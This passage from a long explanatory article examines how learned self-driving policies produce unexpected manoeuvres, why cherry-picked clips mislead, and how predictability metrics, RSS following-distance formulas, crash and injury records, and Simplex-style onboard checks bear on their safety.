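A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse that hits the side of a bus three metres away returns after about 20 billionths of a second, and one that passes under the bus and hits a shoe six metres away returns after about 40. Whether a pulse can reach the shoe depends on the height of the sensor. Suppose the gap under the bus is 30 centimetres high. A pulse from a roof sensor two metres up that passes just below the edge of the bus hits the road about half a metre further on. A pulse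 from a sensor half a metre up descends much more gradually and is still about 10 centimetres above the road at six metres, the height of a shoe. (These dimensions are illustrative.) Some pulses may also have reflected off the road on the way, as Dolgov's word "bounced" suggests, but very little light would have come back by either route.

A single faint return could be a kerb, some litter or a sensor error. Movement helps rule these out. If noise has a 5 per cent chance of producing a return in any given place during one sweep, and the sweeps are independent, it has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of producing three in a row along the path of a walking foot. In *Lidar and Autonomous Cars* (2024), Simon Verghese, then Waymo's director of sensor systems, said the system receives hundreds of millions of sensor readings per second and often needs several seconds of context.

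It is not certain which sensor was responsible. Briefly's *How Waymo's sensors and lidar help robotaxis see what cameras can't* reports that Dolgov showed a similar case at Google's I/O conference, also with a bus in San Francisco, and credits the imaging radar. If this was the same event, one of the accounts names the wrong sensor.

Dolgov's surprise is better evidence of unanticipated behaviour than Tesla's list, because he knows the system well and doubted the log. But Waymo had deliberately trained its software to recognise people from parts of their bodies, and he does not credit an undivided network with the result. He told Cheeky Pint that this would be very difficult for a "black box, purely open loop imitative system". He thinks it helped that Waymo's system also has a structured representation of the world, which can include a person behind a bus whom no camera shows. Waymo has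 fine-tuned a general model of images and text to output driving paths, and Dolgov said that it drives remarkably well in normal conditions but is still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. The company made a similar point in August 2026, in reply to developers who rely on one large network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes it as saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that nobody can press refresh on a machine in the physical world.

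The detection surprised Dolgov, but the response was ordinary and cautious. *Most experienced urban driver* (2021) had already mentioned that Waymo's cars might slow down near a crossing with a blocked view. If the reflection had been noise, slowing down would have delayed the passengers by a second or two. With the puddle, detecting water or an empty lane was ordinary, but the manoeuvre was surprising, and a misjudgement could have caused a head-on collision. A developer can reasonably let a policy slow the car on weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence before letting the car cross the centre line.

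Another of Elluswamy's clips falls between these cases. A car ahead of a Tesla on a highway starts to spin, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car has hit the barrier and rebounded. The prediction is impressive, though the response is simple. But braking that hard for a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision, so false alarms matter as much as successes.

### Stopping at red lights without a rule

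openpilot is driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai, which owners add to ordinary cars. It is known for stopping at traffic lights after learning only from human driving, and comma.ai confirms this in *openpilot 0.9.0*. Its models were "never explicitly told about traffic-lights or stop signs" but learned to obey them. Kendall makes the same claim for Wayve. "We don't program rules that say 'red light, stop'," he says in the University of Auckland's *Alex Kendall* (2024).

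Imitating human drivers could plausibly produce this behaviour. With version 0.9.0, comma.ai began to train the model on speed as well as steering. In a clip of someone waiting at an empty junction, the colour of the light may be the only thing that changes before the driver sets off, so the model has to respond to the colour to match the driver's speed. Nobody programmed the behaviour, but it was hardly unexpected, because comma.ai wanted the model to learn how fast people drive, and people stop at red lights.

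The same post calls this an alpha feature in which "frequent mistakes are expected" and warns drivers to be ready to take over at any time. It doesn't report how many red lights the software missed. comma.ai had also kept some rules. A separate policy still controlled the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver's set speed remained an upper limit. A year later, in *Imitation Learning*, the company's founder, geohot (2023), admitted that the company still used lane lines to prepare its training data, and that some of its hand-coded assumptions broke down more for speed than for steering.

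Speed control continued to fail in ways nobody had programmed. According to *openpilot 0.11*, earlier models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway because the simulator used in training could reproduce only small changes in speed.

Kendall's examples of emergence are a car that edges forward at a blind turn until its sensors have a clear view, and one that slows down in fog. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he attributed both to training with a world model, a network that simulates what will happen next. When the interviewer asked whether reasoning emerges or Wayve trains its models to do it, he said Wayve trains for it deliberately. He also said that systems which combine rules with learning often get "the worst of both worlds", and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to a single line of code. That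 may be true, but if no one can trace an action to its cause, it becomes more important to know how often the machine makes mistakes.

### What a fair count would need

The developers chose all these examples and did not say how often the same software had mishandled comparable situations. If a fleet met 10,000 large puddles a week and handled only 60 per cent of them well, its developer would still have 6,000 good clips to choose from. One clip therefore proves that the policy can make the manoeuvre, but is almost no evidence of how often it does so correctly.

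comma.ai came closer to a fair test in February 2022, when it announced that openpilot would drive to a Taco Bell restaurant without a disengagement by the end of the year. *A drive to Taco Bell* reports that the version available at the time needed nearly a dozen inputs and disengagements on the route, for red lights, fast turns and other problems. comma.ai later completed the drive on a special branch of the code. Because it had named the destination in advance, it could not pick a flattering one afterwards, but a single completed drive says little about performance anywhere else.

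A fair count of the puddle cases would start with a definition written before anyone looked at the results, such as standing water across at least half the lane on a two-way road. It would include every matching encounter, whether the car crossed the centre line, drove through the water or stopped. It would also include every case in which a supervising driver took over, since those are likely to contain the worst mistakes. Reviewers who did not know whether a human or a policy was driving would judge each decision, counting unnecessary caution as well as unsafe crossings. Human drivers and a good rule-based planner would have to be tested on the same scenes, because the claim is that learning does better than rules.

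The count should also include things that resemble puddles. In *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, the blogger qwagrox objects that a network may have learned to steer away from dark, reflective patches, and so might swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid a sheet of black plastic.

A count of cases involving hidden pedestrians would have to include a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph. By that estimate, the car did better than a person, but it evidently had no useful early warning from under the vehicle. Dolgov's case alone would make the system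 seem much better at detecting people it cannot see directly.

Customer reports also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, because they don't include the total number of drives. InsideEVs' *'It Was My First Ticket In 12 Years'* describes a driver who was impressed when her Tesla apparently pulled over for the police by itself. In the comments, other owners said that theirs had run a red light or changed lanes in the middle of a junction.

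Tesla probably has the data for a proper count. Elluswamy says its fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, from which the company extracts rare scenes, and the same methods could find scenes with puddles. Tesla can also replay old failures in simulation. He showed one in which a car had driven too close to a pedestrian, and in the replay a newer network moved over earlier. He calls evaluation the hardest part of the work.

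Some of Tesla's European figures do have denominators. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide collision comparisons do not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or complexity. They also count crashes, so they leave out poor decisions that happened to end safely. Its tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more relevant to the argument. FSD (Supervised) passed all but about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests (98.9 per cent) and 99.7 per cent of crosswalk tests. But Tesla ran these tests itself and gives no result for a rule-based planner on the same routes. Engineers can also write rules for roundabouts and crosswalks, so even a perfect score there would not show that learning handles the puddle better than rules do.

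## The view that a car must be predictable to everyone around it

People who put predictability first argue that road safety depends on road users being able to anticipate what others will do. In their view, a manoeuvre that nobody nearby could foresee is a hazard even if the car carries it out perfectly. When a Tesla moves into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, a reviewer can judge the choice afterwards, but the cyclist behind it and the driver waiting in a side street have to work out what the car will do before it moves.

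Traffic researchers have long defined danger partly by unpredictability. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) quotes a definition from 1980, in which a traffic conflict begins when one road user does something "atypical or unusual" that puts another at risk of a collision unless somebody takes evasive action. Closeness alone is a poor guide to danger, because a cyclist may deliberately pass just behind a moving car without anyone having to react. The paper, written by researchers at Waymo, concludes that driverless cars should avoid surprising other road users, much as driving schools teach learners to be predictable.

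Unpredictable behaviour also makes simulated tests less informative. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical new driving policy that very occasionally performs a "weird action that confuses human drivers" and so causes a crash. A simulator may accurately reproduce people's reactions to the old policy but have no data on their reactions to this action, because no car had done it before. The new policy would then pass in simulation but cause crashes on the road.

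### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed that developers and regulators agree on what each road user may assume about the others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically, starting from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

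For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The terms are:

- **v_r and v_f**, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- **ρ**, the response time, during which the rear car has not yet started to brake;
- **a**, the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time;
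- **b_min**, the least braking that the rear car will then apply until it stops;
- **b_max**, the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car has to allow for.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A human driver who follows 1.5 seconds behind leaves 30 metres, which is less than the minimum.

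Most of the shortfall comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car will. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² or more, the minimum falls to 22 metres and the same 30-metre gap is long enough. Whether the distance at which people ordinarily follow counts as dangerous therefore depends on the braking rates chosen for the calculation.

RSS also prescribes a response when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the rear car can do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided that car does not brake harder than b_max or drive backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same-lane rules with a theorem prover, a program that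 checks each logical step. The rules apply to a car's movements however its software produces them, so a runtime monitor could enforce them on a learned policy.

The same-lane rule in RSS gives the rear driver a limit on how hard the front car might brake, but it doesn't require the front car to have a reason for braking. If a robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag and the driver 30 metres behind hits it, only the driver has broken the rule. RSS therefore makes the driver responsible for the crash, but it doesn't make the robotaxi's stop any easier to foresee.

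### Predictable and legible motion

Research on robot arms is more precise about what an onlooker needs. According to *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Dragan and colleagues introduced a formal distinction between predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, and legible motion, which makes the robot's goal easy to infer before it has finished moving. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that predictable motion is what people would expect if they knew the goal, and is usually short and efficient. Legible motion is for people who don't know the goal, and it often exaggerates the movement towards it.

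Predictable and legible paths can both be computed from a cost function that represents the observer's idea of an efficient path. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes the most predictable path as the one with the lowest cost. The most legible path also reaches the goal, but it would have the highest possible cost for a robot heading anywhere else.

A car coming up behind a stopped delivery van may be about to pass it or stop behind it. The most efficient way to pass is to stay in the middle of the lane and swing out late. A passenger who knows the car is going to pass can predict this, but to others it looks the same as stopping for most of the approach. Moving half a metre to the left much earlier makes the path slightly longer but the intention clearer. Suppose half of all cars pass the van, and 80 per cent of those that pass drift left early, compared with 10 per cent of those that stop. An observer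 who sees the drift can calculate the chance of passing as 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent, before the car crosses the centre line.

Earlier experiments cited in the 2025 paper found that legible motion conveys a robot's intention better than efficient motion does, and that it can make people feel safer. But most of these experiments involved a person watching a robot arm. A car has many observers who see it from different angles, and the early drift that helps the driver behind predict the car's path may alarm an oncoming cyclist. An exaggerated movement also takes up road space that someone else may be using.

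### Measuring surprise

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues wanted to measure how surprising a road user's behaviour is. A standard measure is surprisal, −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that an observer gave to event x beforehand. Suppose a driver near the van gives the car ahead a 70 per cent chance of going round the van, a 25 per cent chance of waiting and a 5 per cent chance of reversing. The surprisals are then 0.5, 2 and 4.3 bits respectively.

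One drawback is that even the most expected event scores above zero. The three researchers therefore propose Residual Information, which is log(P_max / P(x)), where P_max is the probability of the likeliest outcome. In the van example, going round now scores 0, waiting scores 1.5 and reversing scores 3.8. They also propose Antithesis, which compares two predictions of the same future moment made at different times. It counts only increases in the probability of outcomes that had seemed unlikely. If a car has had its indicator on for a while, nobody would be surprised if it changed lanes or if the driver had just forgotten to turn the indicator off, so Antithesis should stay at or near zero in either case. A sudden stop registers early, because braking changes the car's predicted position well before it much affects the current one.

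The probabilities came from a Waymo prediction network trained on recorded traffic. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried the measures on two events, a driver who cut in abruptly and one who stopped suddenly during a right turn. Two events can demonstrate the measures but are too few to validate them, and both involved human drivers rather than Waymo's own cars. The measures also depend on the network's predictions, which may differ from what a person would expect. Developers could still use the measures to test how predictable a new policy is, by scoring its manoeuvres from the position of each nearby road user.

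Surprise matters physically because it delays braking. In Engström, Liu and colleagues' *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Waymo researchers examined 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. All 36 drivers were unimpaired and had their eyes on the road. The researchers marked when the first surprising evidence appeared, such as brake lights on a clear road, and when the car ahead was visibly getting closer, which they defined as its image growing by 0.05 radians per second. They call the time between the two the ramp-up time. On average, drivers responded after

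0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

seconds. Brake lights in front of a red traffic light didn't count as surprising, because a driver expects them and may already be slowing down.

For the driver 30 metres back at 20 m/s, if the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and brakes at 8 m/s² on a clear road, the ramp-up time is about 1.5 seconds and the formula predicts a response time of about 1.3 seconds. If she then brakes at 6 m/s², she needs about 60 metres to stop. She has only 55, the 30-metre gap plus the 25 metres the other car travels while stopping, so she hits it. Had she expected the stop and started braking after half a second, she would have stopped with more than 11 metres to spare, so in this example surprise alone causes the crash. The data scatter widely around the formula, and an individual driver could do much better or worse.

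Waymo has continued this research with a model called ReD (Reference Driver), which Waymo (2026) describes as a benchmark based on a careful, competent human. The company uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. This kind of benchmark can show whether a Waymo copes with other people's surprising behaviour, but not how often it surprises them.

### Crashes and injuries from sudden stops

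Critics of automated cars often cite how frequently other drivers run into the back of them. The truckers' magazine Land Line reports a study in which nearly half of self-driving cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, about twice the share for human drivers. The study linked this to phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't there. It also criticised companies for blaming "inattentive following" by the humans behind.

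Automated cars can have a high share of rear-end crashes without braking badly. Suppose a quarter of human drivers' crashes involve being hit from behind. A robotaxi that was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, but had half as many crashes of every other kind, would have a share of 40 per cent. Many of the reported crashes are also trivial. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. In 45 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph.

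Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines Waymo's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, from August 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but 24 of those Waymos were standing at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would expect a car to stop. Thirteen were moving and six were giving way to someone, so at most these 19 crashes are obvious candidates for surprising braking. The article identifies a couple of crashes that may have followed phantom braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed.

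Some of the clearest errors involved where a Waymo stopped. In October 2025 a routing mistake sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. After it had been stopped for more than two minutes, a Honda pulled out to pass it and collided with a pickup truck. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, a count of rear-end collisions would leave this crash out.

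Understanding AI concluded that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes it reviewed, and that when Waymos did contribute to a crash, it was almost always by being too cautious. Nobody outside Tesla can do the same analysis for its robotaxis, because the company redacts the descriptions from its crash reports.

NHTSA spent four years investigating Teslas for phantom braking, or braking without need, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars. The complaints show that many owners experienced braking they couldn't explain, but not how often it happened per mile or why. They also date from before Tesla moved to a single end-to-end network, so they provide little evidence about its current driving policy.

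The agency's inquiry into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a clearer link to injuries. NHTSA opened it in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's software braked suddenly and motorcyclists were hurt running into them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news report. NHTSA has since closed the case, concluding that a software update had solved the problem.

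TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries to people testing Waymo and Zoox cars in 2024 and 2025, according to an analysis it published at the end of August 2026. It used employers' reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety agency. The injuries included whiplash and sprains, and were mostly caused by hard braking or sharp turns. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025. One of its drivers in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, as SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports.

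These records are incomplete, as Engadget notes, because employers have to report only some injuries. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from them without knowing the hours driven. Test software is also presumably rougher than the version that carries passengers. The records still add to the crash reports because, as 凤凰网 points out, the injuries did not come from collisions, so a car can hurt someone by braking unexpectedly even if nobody is following it.

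### Perception errors and policy choices

People use "phantom braking" for several different faults, which need different repairs. The incidents in these records can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Incident | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Test cars brake for debris that does not exist (Engadget) | Perception error: the response would suit a real object |
| Automated cars stop for harmless objects at the roadside (Engadget, on research at the University of California, Irvine) | Policy choice: the object is real but the response is excessive |
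| A Waymo stops in a Palo Alto crosswalk for a cyclist, who rides into its side (Understanding AI) | Probably a policy choice: driving on might have avoided the collision |
| Zoox's software shuts down and the car stops abruptly (Engadget) | System fault |
| A Waymo stops in a freeway lane (Understanding AI) | Routing error, followed by a poor choice of stopping place |
| A Waymo in Phoenix brakes and changes lane for a dog, and another vehicle hits it from behind (Understanding AI) | Possibly no error: the reason was real, but the driver behind may not have expected the braking |

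Better sensors would help with debris that isn't there, but not with real objects at the roadside. A stop caused by a software shutdown is not evidence about learning, since a hand-written planner would stop just as abruptly.

Even a perception error usually involves a policy choice. Sensors usually provide only uncertain evidence that an object is there, so someone has to decide how much evidence justifies braking. Suppose a developer treats hitting an object as 50 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the probability p of an object is above about 2 per cent, where 50p > 1 − p. Of the stops made right at that threshold, about 98 in 100 are for nothing, and the people in and behind the car will call them phantom braking.

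A needless stop is far worse with a motorcycle close behind the car than on an empty street. A policy that slowed gently on weak evidence of a hazard and braked hard only on strong evidence would give the rider more warning. Engineers can program this adjustment explicitly if the system passes along a list of objects with probabilities.

### When the rule itself surprises people

Developers who favour learning reply that a car can also surprise people by following strict rules. When an Autoware car waits behind a double-parked van, the driver behind it probably expected it to go round and left herself too little room to pull out. A policy trained on human driving would have gone round. Imitation tends to make a car more predictable in common situations like this, but it offers less assurance in rare ones, where the policy has few examples of what people do.

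RSS can also produce odd behaviour if a developer applies it without any margin. If a car is following at exactly the 40-metre minimum and the car ahead slows from 20 to 19 m/s, the minimum rises to about 43 metres. A human would lift off the accelerator. Under RSS the car can do this too, but if the gap is still too small after half a second, it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The driver behind would then see the car brake hard because the one ahead slowed by 1 m/s. A sensible developer would leave a larger gap, but in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it.

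Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They wrote that overly defensive driving "inevitably would confuse other human drivers" and block traffic, and they made usefulness one of the three goals of their RSS model, alongside agreement with how people interpret the law and ease of verification. They rejected a cautious interpretation that would let a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust. In most places, such a car would wait too long and hold up the traffic behind it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

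The proposed solution is therefore to have regulators set the numbers. A very high b_max covers almost anything the car ahead might do, but makes driving extremely defensive. If b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the minimum gap in the example would rise from 40 to 65 metres. A low b_max keeps traffic moving but leaves the rear car at risk if the car ahead brakes unusually hard. Regulators could set different values for robots and humans, or for wet and icy roads, and these values would define what everyone is entitled to assume.

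This is a reasonable way to settle who was at fault, but the people behind a robotaxi will not have read the values. Streetsblog, an American site about street policy, has published a proposal for a plain-language "safety contract" in which companies would explain how their cars behave around blocked lanes, cyclists, school buses and emergency crews. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. An inspector could apply a standard for needless braking without examining the software. The inspector could count how often a car braked harder than, say, 4 m/s² when the recordings showed nothing in or near its path, and compare that rate with that of attentive human drivers on the same roads.

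## The view that learned driving should work inside tested limits

A standard for needless braking would limit what a car does on the road but leave its developer free to choose how the software works. Several developers take a similar approach to their own driving policies. They let training find solutions that no engineer would have written, then use tests and onboard checks to decide which ones the car may use on the road. On this view, a policy may swerve round a puddle if its developer has tested what it does when the oncoming lane is occupied and separate software in the car can block the swerve.

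### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo published its version of this design in December 2025. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that several deadly incidents involving pets had prompted the company to explain itself.

The design starts with a foundation model, a large network that engineers train and then adapt to several tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects and a set of embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning depends on the training. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the next lane is clear, the encoder detects room to pass, and the vision-language model can signal that the car should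 turn round or take another route. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so the car relies on the encoder for immediate reactions.

Waymo's engineers adapt the foundation model into three specialists:

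- **The driver** generates paths that should be safe, comfortable and legal.
- **The simulator** generates traffic that reacts to the driver, along with synthetic camera and lidar data.
- **The critic** searches driving logs for poor behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking.

These large "teacher" models are too big to run in a car or to use for simulating hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo uses each of them to train a smaller "student". In the usual form of this process, called distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Behind the delivery van, a teacher might assign a 60 per cent probability to passing now, 35 per cent to waiting for an oncoming car and 5 per cent to staying put. These probabilities give the student more to learn from than a recording, which contains only what one driver did.

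The driver then improves in two ways. It practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, where the simulator provides the traffic and the critic helps determine the rewards and penalties. It also learns from logs of road driving. When the critic flags poor driving in a log, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them, and uses the simulator and critic to check whether the fix worked. Waymo releases the new version only once it has used its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". It argues for this kind of conclusion in a safety case, which Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough to drive without a human.

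Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of good manual driving, but its cars now produce far more driverless miles than manual ones. The critic therefore matters more now, because a policy that trains on its own driving could reinforce its own bad habits. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But the driver and the critic come from the same foundation model. If that model underestimates how much room a cyclist needs, the driver may pass too close and the critic may not flag it. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which can expose errors that its models share. San Francisco residents' complaints about the honking served a similar purpose.

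A separate validation layer in the car checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and rejects any that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent but also "AI-based", with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it is presumably harder to verify than a short list of rules. Waymo says the foundation model's decoder also produces signals for validating paths, so one error might affect both a path and the check on it. Waymo does not explain in either post how far the layer depends on those signals, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

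### A capable controller and a simple one

Onboard checks of this kind resemble Simplex, a design that Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Simplex combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. The capable controller normally runs the machine. The rule switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe, so engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the rule.

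For a car approaching a stopped van, the simple controller might just brake in a straight line. While the car is heading for the van, the learned policy may keep control as long as

D ≥ vτ + v²/(2b) + m

where D is the distance to the van, τ is the longest delay between a check and the brakes taking effect, v is the highest speed the car could reach in that time, b is the braking rate and m is the gap to leave at the end. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 4 m/s² and a final gap of 1 metre, the limit is 3 + 12.5 + 1, or 16.5 metres. If the car is still heading for the van when it reaches that distance, the simple controller takes over. The car will then stop in time whatever the policy was about to do, and nobody has to understand the policy to know this.

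However, the guarantee holds only if the numbers are accurate. On ice, the car might brake at only 1 m/s², which raises the limit to 54 metres. A monitor still set for 4 m/s² will switch far too late.

Stopping isn't always safe either, because a car that brakes beside the van in the oncoming lane is left facing traffic. The simple controller therefore has to be able to finish the pass or drop back behind the van. Before the car crosses the centre line, the switching rule must confirm that one of these will remain possible. The added manoeuvres make the simple controller more complicated and so harder to verify.

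A reader commenting on Understanding AI's article pointed out that openpilot also separates its main software from a small safety processor, which checks commands before they reach the car. According to the reader, only this processor needs hardware-level validation, and the main computer can be built to ordinary commercial standards, like a smartphone.

### How NVIDIA and Aurora set their limits

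The chip maker NVIDIA sells driving software that is closer to Simplex than Waymo's published design is. In a diagram by NVIDIA (2025), an end-to-end network and a modular system both plan a path. Guardrails check the network's plan, and the car follows either that plan or a fallback from the modular system. NVIDIA describes the modular system's perception and planning as safety-certified. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs both systems in parallel to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

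NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when the evaluator is not very confident about a situation, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", as quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). The rule for the van depends instead on distance and speed. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, for example by classifying a sheet of black plastic as a puddle. A switch based on confidence alone would leave that network in control, so the physical checks in the guardrails have to catch the error.

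The CLA cannot yet show whether this arrangement is safe without a human. Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, called it "a very sophisticated level two system" in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), which means a driver has to supervise it.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, applies its limits while the software is choosing a path. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a system that proposes many possible paths, ranks them and follows the best one, repeating this many times a second. It proposes only paths that a truck can physically drive. The ranking comes mostly from expert human driving, through a learned reward R for each path in the current scene. Under the model that Bagnell uses, rewards and probabilities are interchangeable:

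P(path) = exp(R(path)) / sum of exp(R) over all proposed paths

If the only two proposals are easing off for a merging car, with a reward of 3, and holding speed, with a reward of 1, their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. Training adjusts R to maximise the probability of the paths that experts took.

Aurora's engineers add invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as an example. Other invariants cover events that even expert drivers have rarely faced, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, where recordings of human driving may be missing or misleading. If an invariant rules out the highest-ranked path, the truck can follow the next one instead of making an emergency stop.

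Edge Case, a safety consultancy, audited Aurora's safety case for three months and concluded that it was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. Those findings concern the quality of the argument, not how often the truck makes mistakes. Edge Case disclosed that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on the consultancy's board.

### Judging a surprising log

A policy can pass every check and still do something that worries the engineers who read the log. Developers describe parts of a procedure for such cases. In the combined procedure, engineers look for the cause, replay the scene with small changes, and compare the behaviour with the law and with safety margins. They then keep the behaviour, retrain the policy, restrict what it may do, or recall the software.

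The obvious explanation for a car's behaviour may be wrong. Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a test car that repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after researchers removed it. CW-Net, a tool for explaining the planner's decisions, showed that the experimental planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. If the engineers had trusted the first explanation, they might have trained the policy to respond less to cones. In another test, the car stopped properly for a cyclist, but the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. Engineers should therefore investigate some good outcomes too.

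In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light in a British city when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The taxi steers left, rolls two wheels over the kerb at 5 km/h and stops on the pavement. The ambulance gets through and nobody is hurt. No engineer wrote a rule for this manoeuvre, and a critic flags the log because the wheels left the road.

The engineers think the taxi may have responded to the ambulance, copied the car in front when it pulled over, or mistaken the kerb for a driveway entrance. They replay the log in closed-loop simulation, changing one thing at a time. Without the ambulance, the taxi stays in the queue. When the ambulance is present but the car in front stays still, the taxi mounts the kerb again, so it wasn't just copying. When they raise the kerb from 8 to 20 centimetres, the taxi stops against it, which suggests that it had detected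 the lower kerb too.

They then run 2,000 replays with wider changes. The taxi mounts the kerb for fire engines as well as ambulances, which seems reasonable, but it also does so in 30 per cent of runs with a breakdown truck flashing amber lights. It never mounts the kerb when a pedestrian is visible on that stretch of pavement. In 400 of the runs a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus shelter, and in 12 of these the taxi stops less than half a metre from them.

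The law is not clear on this. Under rule 219 of Britain's Highway Code, drivers should let an ambulance pass but avoid mounting the kerb, and rule 145 forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency. The developer's lawyers would have to decide whether an ambulance stuck at a red light counts as an emergency. The engineers can at least measure the benefit, since the ambulance waits another 20 seconds in replays where the taxi stays on the road.

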